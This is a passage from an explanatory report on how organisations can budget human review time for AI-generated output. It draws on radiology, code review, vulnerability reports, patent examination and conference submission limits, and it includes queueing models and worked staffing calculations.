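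None of these doctors were checking AI output, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) combined AI advice with time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown for half the images.

Time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often. Experts who had been on the right side of a 25% clinical threshold moved to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate, in 19 of 280 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Both totals include estimates where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong AI estimates must have been higher.

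In those 19 cases, though, the experts' errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the images, they also gave the AI's estimate more weight when hurried. An organisation that counted only wrong decisions would have missed this effect.

With so few cases, the difference in the size of the errors could be due to chance, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically. They note that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not a countdown. AI helped the experts overall. Their average error was 12.2 points with AI and a countdown, compared with 13.6 with neither.

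### Why workplace records can mislead

Comparing checking times with errors in an organisation's own records may not be a good substitute for an experiment. At one large academic hospital, such a comparison seemed to show that slower reading was worse. Neuroradiologists averaged 16.3 minutes per examination on the 564 in which they made an error, and 14.8 minutes on the 1,019 in which they didn't. Longer reading times were still associated with more errors after the researchers adjusted for workload and other factors.

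The likely explanation is that difficult scans take longer and are also easier to get wrong. This effect can be strong. In the search model, an analyst who spends 6 minutes on simple briefings (κ = 2) and 15 minutes on complicated ones (κ = 10) would miss 5% of the errors in the simple briefings and 22% in the complicated ones. In the records, longer checks would go with more missed errors, but cutting the complicated checks to 6 minutes would raise their miss rate to 55%.

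Records can also make extra time look more useful than it is, because finding something takes time. Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023), in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, found signs of both problems in a breast-screening trial in Oslo. On ordinary mammograms, readings that missed a cancer took a median of 48 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for readings of healthy women. The difficulty of the cases probably explains much of that difference. On three-dimensional images, the difference almost disappeared (78 seconds and 76).

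The pattern was reversed for one group of cancers that readers found only on the three-dimensional images. In one arm of the trial, readers who found these cancers took a median of 224 seconds, compared with 58.5 seconds for those who missed them. Some may have found the cancer because they looked longer, but a radiologist who notices a suspicious mass also spends time examining and scoring it, and the recorded time includes both the search and this later work.

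Researchers can partly solve this by measuring how long each person spends on cases where they find nothing. Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026) did so with 31,780 colonoscopies in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*. In the raw records, where the time included removing growths, the predicted share of examinations with an adenoma rose from 13.6% at six minutes to 21.0% at eight, or 3.7 percentage points per minute. When the researchers compared 107 doctors by their average time on examinations without findings, each extra minute was associated with an increase of only about 1.5 points. The gain flattened beyond about seven minutes, which is consistent with diminishing returns from longer searches.

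*Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) used the same approach with seven radiologists who read 5,191 CT scans of the bowel. Those who spent longer on scans they judged normal found somewhat more polyps. But slower radiologists may also be more careful or more skilled, so neither study can show what would happen if the faster ones slowed down.

Both the time reviewers spend on each case and how much they find can change during a busy day. Obaro and colleagues found that radiologists confirmed polyps in 12.3% of the first scans they read each day and 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. At one of the two hospitals they sped up as the day went on, but at the other their time per normal scan stayed the same. The researchers suspect fatigue. If they are right, reviewers will catch less in twelve minutes at the end of a long run of reviews than at the beginning.

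*Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with workload. Neuroradiologists made 1.34 recorded errors per 1,000 examinations in shifts of up to 19 examinations, and 3.03 in shifts of 67 to 90. The second rate is 2.26 times the first, or 126% higher, though the paper reports it as 226% higher. The researchers did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans. They suggest that busy shifts may contain more simple scans, in which case these figures would understate the effect of workload.

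The records also contain only the errors somebody later noticed. The overall recorded rate was 2.36 per 1,000, or about 0.24%, while Ivanovic and colleagues cite major error rates of 2% to 6% in radiology generally. If the hospital's true rate was in that range, its records included at most about one error in eight.

To learn how much extra time helps, an organisation has to vary the time reviewers get. It could add known errors to ordinary drafts and assign reviewers at random to five or ten minutes per draft. If reviewers with five minutes caught half the errors, κ would be about 7.2 minutes, and the model would predict that those with ten would catch 75%. A result near 75% would support longer checks. If reviewers with ten minutes caught only 55%, better evidence or training would probably help them more than extra time.

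## When AI output outgrows the people who check it

When an analyst has several drafts to check, every minute spent on one keeps the others waiting. AI speeds up drafting but doesn't add reviewers, so the wait can grow even when each draft takes less human time than before. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out when this happens.

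### Review as a queue

In their model, tasks arrive at random times and wait for people to deal with them one by one. A task done by hand takes a varying amount of time. A task drafted by AI takes a review of fixed length and, if an error escapes, rework by the same people. For one reviewer, the average wait before work on a task begins is

*W* = *λE*[*T*²] / (2(1 − *λE*[*T*])).

Here *W* is the wait in hours, *λ* (lambda) is the average number of tasks arriving per hour, and *T* is the human time a task takes, including any rework. *E*[*T*] and *E*[*T*²] are the averages of *T* and *T*². *λE*[*T*] is the reviewer's *utilisation*, the share of working time that the tasks fill.

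The wait grows with utilisation because the bottom of the fraction shrinks as the reviewer has less spare time. At 100% or more, the queue keeps growing. The wait also grows with the spread of task times, because squaring gives long tasks extra weight. Six one-hour tasks add 6 to the sum of squares, while one six-hour task adds 36. Everything that arrives during the six-hour task has to wait for it to end.

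In an invented example, 0.7 tasks arrive per hour. A task done by hand takes one hour on average, and *E*[*T*²] is 1.25. With AI, the reviewer spends either 12 or 24 minutes on each draft, and an escaped error causes six hours of rework. The example assumes that errors escape from 8% of the shorter reviews and 3% of the longer ones. With the 12-minute review, 92% of tasks take 0.2 hours and 8% take 6.2 hours, so *E*[*T*] is 0.68 and *E*[*T*²] is 3.11. The table also shows the wait when more tasks arrive.

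| Method | Average human time per task (hours) | Wait at 0.7 tasks an hour (hours) | Wait at 0.9 tasks an hour (hours) | Wait at 1.1 tasks an hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1.00 | 1.46 | 5.63 | Grows without limit |
| AI, 12-minute review | 0.68 | 2.08 | 3.61 | 6.79 |
| AI, 24-minute review | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 2.10 |

At 0.7 tasks an hour, AI with the 12-minute review cuts human time per task by 32% but makes tasks wait 37 minutes longer. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap the "variance wedge". A manager who tracked only average time per task would think the team had become more responsive. Doubling the review to 24 minutes cuts the wait by more than half and also reduces total human time, because each error caught saves six hours.

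Above about 0.82 tasks an hour, the 12-minute review gives shorter waits than working by hand, because when a reviewer is close to full capacity, the lower average time shortens waits more than the occasional long job lengthens them. AI is therefore most likely to slow the queue of a team with plenty of slack.

In the model, the reviewer does the rework straight after the review, but in practice an escaped error usually comes back later as a new job. If those jobs came back at random times, the wait with 12-minute reviews would be about 1.95 hours, still longer than the wait for work done by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo also note that real work tends to arrive in bursts around deadlines, which lengthens waits, and that the bottleneck is often a few senior reviewers rather than the whole team.

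### Why a busy reviewer checks less

The previous section's formula for the best checking time counted each minute of review as one minute lost. When tasks are queuing, that minute delays the tasks behind as well, so more than one minute is lost. If the reviewer in the example added one minute to every 24-minute review and caught no more errors, the average wait would grow by 1.7 minutes at 0.7 tasks an hour and by 14 minutes at 1.2 tasks an hour.

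Bartolucci and Vivo describe a reviewer who glances at each draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and checks it only if that risk is above a threshold:

threshold = *θ*/(*aK*).

The cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other tasks, is *θ* (theta). The rate at which checking catches errors is *a* (one divided by the average search time), and the loss from an error that gets through is *K*. When the queue gets longer, *θ* rises and so does the threshold, so the reviewer passes more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest.

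The main example in the previous section had an average search time of five minutes, a 10% error rate and a threshold of 0.85%. If delays tripled the cost of each minute of review, the threshold would rise to 2.5% and the best check would shorten from 12.3 minutes to 6.8. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's own calculations, risky drafts become more common, the extra checking slows the queue, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. As the drafts get worse, the reviewer therefore starts passing some with almost a one-in-three chance of an error. The reviewer in the model is attentive and weighs the costs correctly, though a manager might mistake this behavior for complacency.

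The argument is weaker when escaped errors return to the same reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo hold *E*[*T*²] constant when they value the reviewer's time, but a longer check also prevents some of the six-hour jobs that cause most of the waiting. The escape rates in the worked example fit the search formula from the previous section if 21% of drafts are faulty and an error takes about 12 minutes to find. On those figures, waits are shortest when a check lasts about 37 minutes at 0.7 tasks an hour and 31 minutes at 1.2. The best check gets shorter as load rises, but a 12-minute check is too short at any load. Cutting checks much further makes sense for the reviewer only if somebody else does the rework or the reviewer's manager never counts it.

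### When AI relieves an overloaded team

At 1.1 tasks an hour, a reviewer who works by hand can never catch up. AI can fix this only if it reduces the total human time per task:

review time + (escape rate × rework time) < time by hand.

If a review takes 12 minutes and rework takes six hours, the AI adds to the overload when errors get past review in more than about 13% of tasks, however quickly it produces drafts.

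Enough of the work must also go through the AI. In the example, the queue keeps growing unless the reviewer routes at least 28% of tasks through the AI with 12-minute reviews, or 22% with 24-minute reviews. Those minimum shares would leave the reviewer no spare time, so a workable share is higher.

The relief may not last, because people may ask for more work when drafts take little effort to produce. If arrivals rose to 1.5 tasks an hour, a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each review would be overloaded again, even if every task went through the AI. Bartolucci and Vivo leave this extra demand out of their calculations, but they mention that it would matter where AI makes requests easier to submit.

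### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of code changes merged into the company's products per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

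The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues link about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so it may have had other causes. Conditions were unusually favourable, with many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

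The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company used automated review to handle much of the difference.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
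| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Approvals without comments made up the same share of a much larger total. The median reviewer gave about twice as many as before but still commented on about three changes a month. The queue model would predict this, though a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may also approve without a comment.

If the shares apply to the same periods as the totals, human reviewers commented on roughly 65 changes for every 39 they had commented on before. But the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

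The company's overall delay figures also made the review queue look better than it was. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took more than 66 hours from the first saved work to the merge. That figure fell in early 2026 because more changes avoided the review queue, not because reviewers had caught up. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the rise, more than 114 at the peak, and still more than about 73 in 2026.

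### Did quality fall?

He and colleagues checked in several ways whether quality had declined at this company under lighter human review. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project in the week after merging an AI-labelled change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so AI users seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

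This is serious evidence that less human review doesn't always mean worse work. The load on reviewers doubled and almost a third of changes went without human review, but neither measure showed a jump in repairs. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few errors that lead to a revert or a quick fix, or perhaps the automated reviewers caught those errors instead. The data can't separate these explanations, because automated review reached all the developers at about the same time.

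Both measures would miss many errors. The measure of later fixes counted only fixes that the same author opened in the same project within 7 or 14 days. It would miss an error that a colleague fixed, or one in a year-end calculation that nobody ran until December. The measure of reverts counted a problem only if someone noticed it and undid the change instead of patching it. He and colleagues had no records of outages or reported defects, and they point out that their measures don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain.

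The researchers' own result on bug fixes leaves room for doubt. At the usage levels of April 2026, developers made on average 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. They may have used the extra capacity to fix old defects, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI introduced. Part of the difference may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, since the researchers sorted changes mainly by title.

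Any decline in quality may also be small. Suppose 10% of changes contain an error, human reviewers catch half of these, and automated review catches none. Raising the share of changes without human review from 11% to 32% would let errors through in only about one more change in every 100. Reverts would reveal only some of these errors. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers fully review a random sample of merged changes, including some that no human had checked, and count the errors.

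The result carries over best to work where errors show up quickly and can be undone. Software teams, for example, have automatic tests and can restore the previous version. But a wrong figure in a board paper may influence a decision before anyone notices it, and a missed diagnosis can cause permanent harm.

### How much agent code goes unreviewed

Public software projects moved in the opposite direction from the company. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured how often projects merged code from AI agents without any human review. The share was over 50% in mid-2025. By early 2026 it had fallen toward the rate for human-written code, which stayed steady at about 14%.

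That finding also contrasts with the rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found among individual reviewers, but both can be true. A project may require a review of every change while its reviewers get less demanding.

Whether agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code also depends on how the developer who set the agent to work is counted. That developer was the only person who examined the code for 40.1% of agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent code gets more independent review if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. An organisation that reports its review rate should therefore state whether people can review work they requested from an AI.

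A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, also suggests a bottleneck. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports their estimate that autonomous agents increased *commits* (saved units of code) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases to users by 30%. On these figures, a release contains about twice as many commits as before. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human and organisational steps that haven't sped up as much as coding. These include testing and deployment as well as review, so the gap doesn't measure the shortage of reviewers alone. Part of the gap may also arise because agents save their work in smaller pieces.

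### A backlog of reported software flaws

When AI looks for security flaws, someone has to check each flaw it reports. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models to find and fix flaws in software. It also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to the project's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to *maintainers*, the people who look after each software project, and knew of 629 fixes.

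Poireault (2026), in the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a less favourable count by the security company VulnCheck, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to definitions. VulnCheck counted entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied. The fixed share is about 4% by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's. Neither company is neutral, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

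Some of the gap is just delay. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the public list grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November, so maintainers had little time to deal with many of the reports. The list gained only 15 fixes in that time, but Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, so the number of fixes listed is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work.

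Even so, models produce findings faster than people can check them, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human capacity to check them as the bottleneck. The new service sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page accordingly recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports.

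The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen were not security flaws, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. The outside firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but those confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Neither the results from one project nor the 94.2% rate can show how accurate unchecked reports are in general.

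Waiting also creates more work. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, and argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find the flaw first. Maintainers could reduce the harm from a long queue by taking the most serious reports first, but they would need reliable ratings, and ratings would not help them much if nearly every report were marked urgent. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

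### Measuring the time that checking takes

Counting reports is easier than measuring the working time they take. The figure of almost two hours for each piece of workslop comes from a survey that relied on workers' own estimates. BetterUp Labs, one of the two groups that ran the survey, belongs to a company that sells coaching to employers and so has a commercial interest in workplace problems of this kind.

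People can badly misjudge how long AI-assisted work takes. In an early-2025 trial that Bhati describes, METR, which evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between expected and measured time is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

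Computer records don't depend on memory, but they often don't separate time spent working from time spent waiting. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer than others of similar size to get from the first human review to the merge. Reviewers may have spent that extra time reading the code or doing something else. Google has measured active work separately for authors, who according to Bhati spend about 60 minutes on an average change between sending it for review and submitting it, but that figure leaves out the reviewer's time.

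Bartolucci and Vivo recommend tracking each task after the reviewer passes it on, and recording both review time and any later rework. The rare long jobs matter most, so the records have to cover many tasks over a long period. In the worked example with 12-minute reviews, 100 tasks would produce only about eight cases of rework. If recording stopped when the reviewer approved each draft, the records would show 12 minutes of human time per task, when the true average is 41.

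## Building review time into job roles

An organisation that knows how long its checks take still has to set aside time for them. Most reviewers also have delivery work, and they tend to put it first when they don't have time for both. Suppose an analyst has two hours left on a Friday afternoon to finish a client report due by five and check three AI briefings. If the report is late, the client complains and the manager hears about it the same day. If the analyst skims the briefings, nothing happens until somebody relies on a wrong figure, perhaps months later, and someone in another department may have to repair the damage.

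Performance measures can make this worse. US hospitals often measure a radiologist's output in relative value units, points that depend on the type of scan. *Radiologist burnout* describes growing pressure on radiologists to earn more points as payments decline. A second look at a difficult scan takes time but earns no extra points.

AI may save time for the person who submits work but take up more of the reviewer's time. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who review code. Since AI-written changes became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen the number of changes to review increase, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Rahman and colleagues use "reviewability debt" to mean the work that falls to reviewers when a change arrives without reasons, tests or someone to maintain it. They recruited partly from projects known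 to receive AI-written code, so the percentages probably don't hold for all reviewers.

### Patent examiners who got less time

The best evidence on review time fixed by job role comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners search earlier patents and publications, known as *prior art*, to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The office sets the hours for each application by technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. For simple tools, the same grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

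Patent examiners have output targets. They can earn at most two credits per application, mainly for the first decision and for closing the case, and they earn nothing extra for a longer search. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't give a reason to reject it must grant the patent.

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications that closed between 2002 and 2012. The same examiners granted more patents after each promotion. An examiner's grant rate was 17.9 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or nearly 8 points higher after controlling for experience.

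Examiners also appeared to search less. With every promotion after the first, they contributed a smaller share of a patent's cited prior art, with the rest coming from the applicant. Obviousness rejections, which take the longest because the examiner has to combine several documents, became a smaller share of all rejections.

The extra patents seem to have been weaker than the rest. *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman* describes a comparison of inventions whose owners also sought patents in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents issued by grade 14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to win approval from both foreign offices than those issued by grade 7 examiners.

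### Why following promotions helps

Following each examiner through several promotions avoids the bias that could arise from comparing senior examiners with junior ones, since the people who stay and win promotion may have been more lenient from the start. Supervisors assign applications largely at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't receive better ones.

Greater experience doesn't explain the jumps in grant rates after promotion. Examiners often stay in one grade for years, gaining experience while their hours stay the same, and in those periods their grant rates eventually fell. Examiners who had been at grade 14 for more than eight years granted patents at a rate 8 percentage points lower than in their first years in the grade. Their pay also rose during this time, so higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either.

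Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as a cause of the rise in grants, because the last two promotions in the study also allow examiners to sign off more decisions alone. Grants rose after earlier promotions too, but most examiners pass through the lowest grades so quickly that the effects of promotion and experience are difficult to separate. Grants also rose after the move from grade 12 to grade 13, which is the most informative promotion because examiners often spend more than a year at grade 12 and their supervision doesn't change when they move up.

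In 2010 the office gave all examiners two more hours per application, which also allowed a test that didn't depend on promotions. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, studied secondary drug patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes a drug. The patents improved on a measure of likely validity after the change. The office also began giving partial credits for more kinds of work that year, so the extra hours may not explain the whole improvement.

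After a promotion reduced the time examiners had, the chance that their secondary drug patents were valid fell by 10 percentage points, then recovered within a year. Examiners may have learned to work within the shorter time. Patents on active ingredients, which are easier to search for, showed no such fall. If review of AI output is similar, cutting review time will harm the difficult checks most, and a manager who looks only at the easy ones may see no harm.

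### What more time would cost and save

*Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Wasserman and Frakes, 2019) concludes that giving patent examiners more time would save more than it costs. Doubling their time would cost about $660 million a year. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the paper estimates savings of more than $490 million from fewer lawsuits, more than $110 million from fewer challenges before the office's own appeal board, and about $300 million from fewer rounds of argument between applicants and examiners.

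The result depends on uncertain figures. Fewer lawsuits and challenges would save about $600 million, which is less than the cost, so doubling the time pays for itself only if the saving from fewer rounds is included. The two researchers put that saving at $301 million on the patent law blog Patently-O (2018), but Wasserman's answers to the senator put it at $602 million or more. The estimate that doubling the time would prevent about 80,000 patents a year also assumes that the grant rate would fall by 19 percentage points, a figure from an updated analysis. If the rate fell by 8 points, the figure in the 2014 study, and the legal savings shrank in proportion, total savings would be about $550 million with the lower figure for rounds and $850 million with the higher one.

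These sums leave out the harm that invalid patents do to the public, such as higher prices. Including it would strengthen the case for more time. However, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) disputes the premise that the office grants many bad patents. The 2014 study assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. The comparison with the European and Japanese patent offices supports this, though those offices can also be wrong.

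The patent office would pay for the extra hours, while most of the savings would go to applicants and to companies that avoid lawsuits. On a fixed budget, the office would also process fewer applications, so Frakes and Wasserman suggest that it charge higher examination fees. A department that pays for review to reduce another department's rework is in the same position. Its manager has little reason to agree to the extra review unless the organisation also moves some money or staff to the department.

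A patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, much of it looking for documents that nobody has supplied, and has to defend a rejection against the applicant's arguments. A reviewer of AI output often spends minutes comparing a draft with known sources. The size of the effect therefore doesn't carry over to AI review, but the direction probably does wherever reviewers, like examiners, have to accept anything they can't fault in the time they have.

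### Ways to protect the time

Employers can set aside time for review or limit how much work reviewers receive. The table compares five methods, and most organisations would need more than one.

| Method | Who decides | Main cost | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in the job plan | Manager and employee, sometimes with a union | Less delivery work | Urgent tasks fill the hours |
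| Cap on items per reviewer | Department head or professional body | More reviewers or a longer queue | Work goes to people outside the cap |
| Targets that count review | Whoever sets performance goals | Time spent on records and audits | Reviewers approve quickly to raise their numbers |
| Unreviewed work waits | Whoever owns the process | Late delivery | Reviewers approve without reading, or managers call everything urgent |
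| Limits on submissions | Whoever receives the work | Some good work stays out | People submit under other names |

A job plan has to start from how people spend their time. In 2009, Ireland's Faculty of Radiologists surveyed public hospitals and received answers from 28 of 38 departments. According to *Review of the Irish Radiology Workforce*, radiologists spent an average of 32% of their time on work that the usual activity counts missed, including teaching, administration and preparing for meetings about patients. A department with enough scans to fill ten radiologists' whole working weeks would therefore need about 15 radiologists (10/0.68). Managers can easily underestimate the staff needed for AI review in the same way, if they multiply the number of drafts by the time per check and forget reviewers' other work.

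A cap on the number of AI reviews is simple to state. In radiology, for example, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends a threshold of 12,000 examinations a year, or about 55 a day over 220 working days, according to *Towards equity*, a study of radiology in South Africa's Western Cape. The study also found that radiologists at the province's university hospitals gave priority to CT, MRI and other complex scans, which left less time for ordinary X-rays. Non-radiologists typically interpreted the unreported X-rays informally. A cap on AI reviews could similarly push drafts toward colleagues with no training in checking them.

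Some employers set a minimum workload for reviewers but no maximum. Britain's breast screening programme required film readers to report at least 5,000 cases a year, which keeps them in practice, but Rogers, Bradley and colleagues (2012) noted in *Film-reading workload in the West Midlands* that it set no upper limit. Over three years, the busiest reader in their region reported 49,053 cases, more than 16,000 a year.

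Including review in staff targets makes the work visible, but the choice of unit matters. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* reports that European sites calculate workload in very different ways, often to make it look as large as possible or to increase income. Reviewers do best by approving quickly if a manager counts approvals, and can raise their numbers by changing correct outputs if the manager counts corrections. It is safer to credit the hours spent on review and use audits to judge its quality.

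A rule that work must wait until it is reviewed reverses the patent office's presumption, under which work goes out if the reviewer runs out of time. The rule also makes the delay visible to whoever wants the work, giving them a reason to ask for more reviewers. Somebody needs the authority to enforce the rule when a deadline is close. Even then, it guarantees only that someone approves the work, not that they read it carefully. At the software company that set out to double its output, human reviewers approved about half of all changes without commenting.

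### Limiting what people submit

Academic conferences have gone furthest in limiting the work that reaches reviewers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the two years before its 2027 edition. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The 99-member programme committee voted for experimental rules after long debate, and the steering committee approved them.

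Each person may author at most five STOC submissions, though they can ask the chair for an exception. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

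The video takes much more of the authors' time than of the reviewers', who don't have to watch it. Watching videos for all 1,665 papers on the public list of STOC submissions would take at least 555 hours. The requirement moves part of the work of review back to the people who ask for it. It may also keep out correct work by people who explain it badly, and a confident speaker could rehearse an explanation of an AI-written proof.

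Submissions still doubled. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The limits may therefore have prevented a larger rise, but one year's total isn't enough to tell. A limit per author also doesn't stop the number of authors from growing, and a group can spread its papers among its members.

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, set a looser limit of 20 papers per author for 2027. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. A second rule, which may matter more, allows each author to submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the previous year's submissions had no such author, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a computer vision conference,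 contain a similar rule and a limit of 25 papers.

Rules like these tie the supply of reviewers to the demand for them, but they also reward anyone who can find a qualified co-author. ICLR acknowledges that qualified reviewers may offer to put their names on papers they didn't work on, and asks people to report this. It also accepts that the limits will hold back some good work.

An office could adapt the idea by limiting each person to three AI drafts in the review queue at a time, and requiring a short note with each draft that lists its sources and what the sender has checked. Rahman and colleagues' respondents were more willing to review AI-written code when it had a limited scope, clear reasons, evidence of testing and a named owner. Some software projects already have such conditions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular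 GitHub projects, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

### How many hours to set aside

A team can estimate its weekly allowance with

hours = (*n* × (*V* + *e* × *c*) + training) / *u*.

Here *n* is the number of outputs a week, *V* is the hours per check, *e* is the share of outputs with an escaped error and *c* is the hours of rework each escaped error causes. The last term, *u*, is the share of the allowance the team plans to fill. It has to be below 1, because drafts arrive unevenly and waits grow quickly when reviewers have no spare time.

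Suppose a team of ten receives 150 AI-drafted briefings a week. Checking each one takes 34 minutes, including corrections. As in the earlier examples, 10% of drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, so 2% go out with an error, and each of these takes ten hours to repair. Team members spend an average of an hour a week each on training and unaided practice, and the team plans to fill 80% of the allowance.

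| Part of the allowance | Calculation | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 150 × 34 minutes | 85 |
| Rework | 150 × 2% × 10 hours | 30 |
| Training and practice | 10 people × 1 hour | 10 |
| Slack | 125/0.8 − 125 | 31 |
| Total | | 156 |

A team of ten people who each work 35 hours a week, with one usually away, has 315 working hours a week. Review takes half of that time, or about 17 hours a week for each person present. A manager who counted only the checks would set aside 85 hours, little more than half of what the team needs for review.

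The allowance has to change with the volume of work. If the team received 300 briefings a week, it would need 300 hours for review and have almost no time for anything else. The manager can also use the formula to calculate how many drafts the team can review. If other delivery work needs 200 hours, 115 remain for review, enough for about 107 briefings a week. The manager can then accept that limit, add reviewers or reduce the other work.

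Halving the checks to 17 minutes would save 42.5 hours a week, but it would add 45 hours of rework if the share of briefings with a missed error rose from 2% to 5%. If another team did that rework, the reviewers' manager would see only the saving. Whoever sets the time allowed for review should therefore count rework done by any team, and replace these illustrative figures with the team's own.

### Objections to protected time

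Other work may fill the protected hours, since writing them into a job plan doesn't remove the deadlines that took them in the first place. In a small survey of radiographers who read mammograms for Britain's breast screening programme, Newman, in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, found that interruptions to their reading time were frequent, though only 37% of those invited replied. A team can reduce the risk by booking review hours in the calendar and recording how many of them reviewers use. If reviewers use nine of their 17 hours while all the briefings still go out, either the checks take less time than planned or people are skimping on them, and an audit can show which.

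AI still saves time in the example, despite the objection that so much checking would cancel the gain. Checks, rework and training take 50 minutes per briefing, compared with 90 minutes to write one by hand, so the saving is 40 minutes. A manager who counted only the checking time would expect to save 56 minutes. With the same rework and training, the saving would disappear if a check took 74 minutes, as it might for a document full of judgements.

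Evidence from radiology gives some support to this worry. *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future*, a 2021 study, assessed how recent research would affect radiologists' workload if hospitals adopted it. Applying more than 86% of the AI studies would have increased the workload, mostly because processing and reading would take longer. These were projections, and AI tools have improved a great deal since. Where proper review uses up all the time AI saves, it makes sense to stop using AI for that task, because skipping the review only shifts work to whoever deals with the errors.

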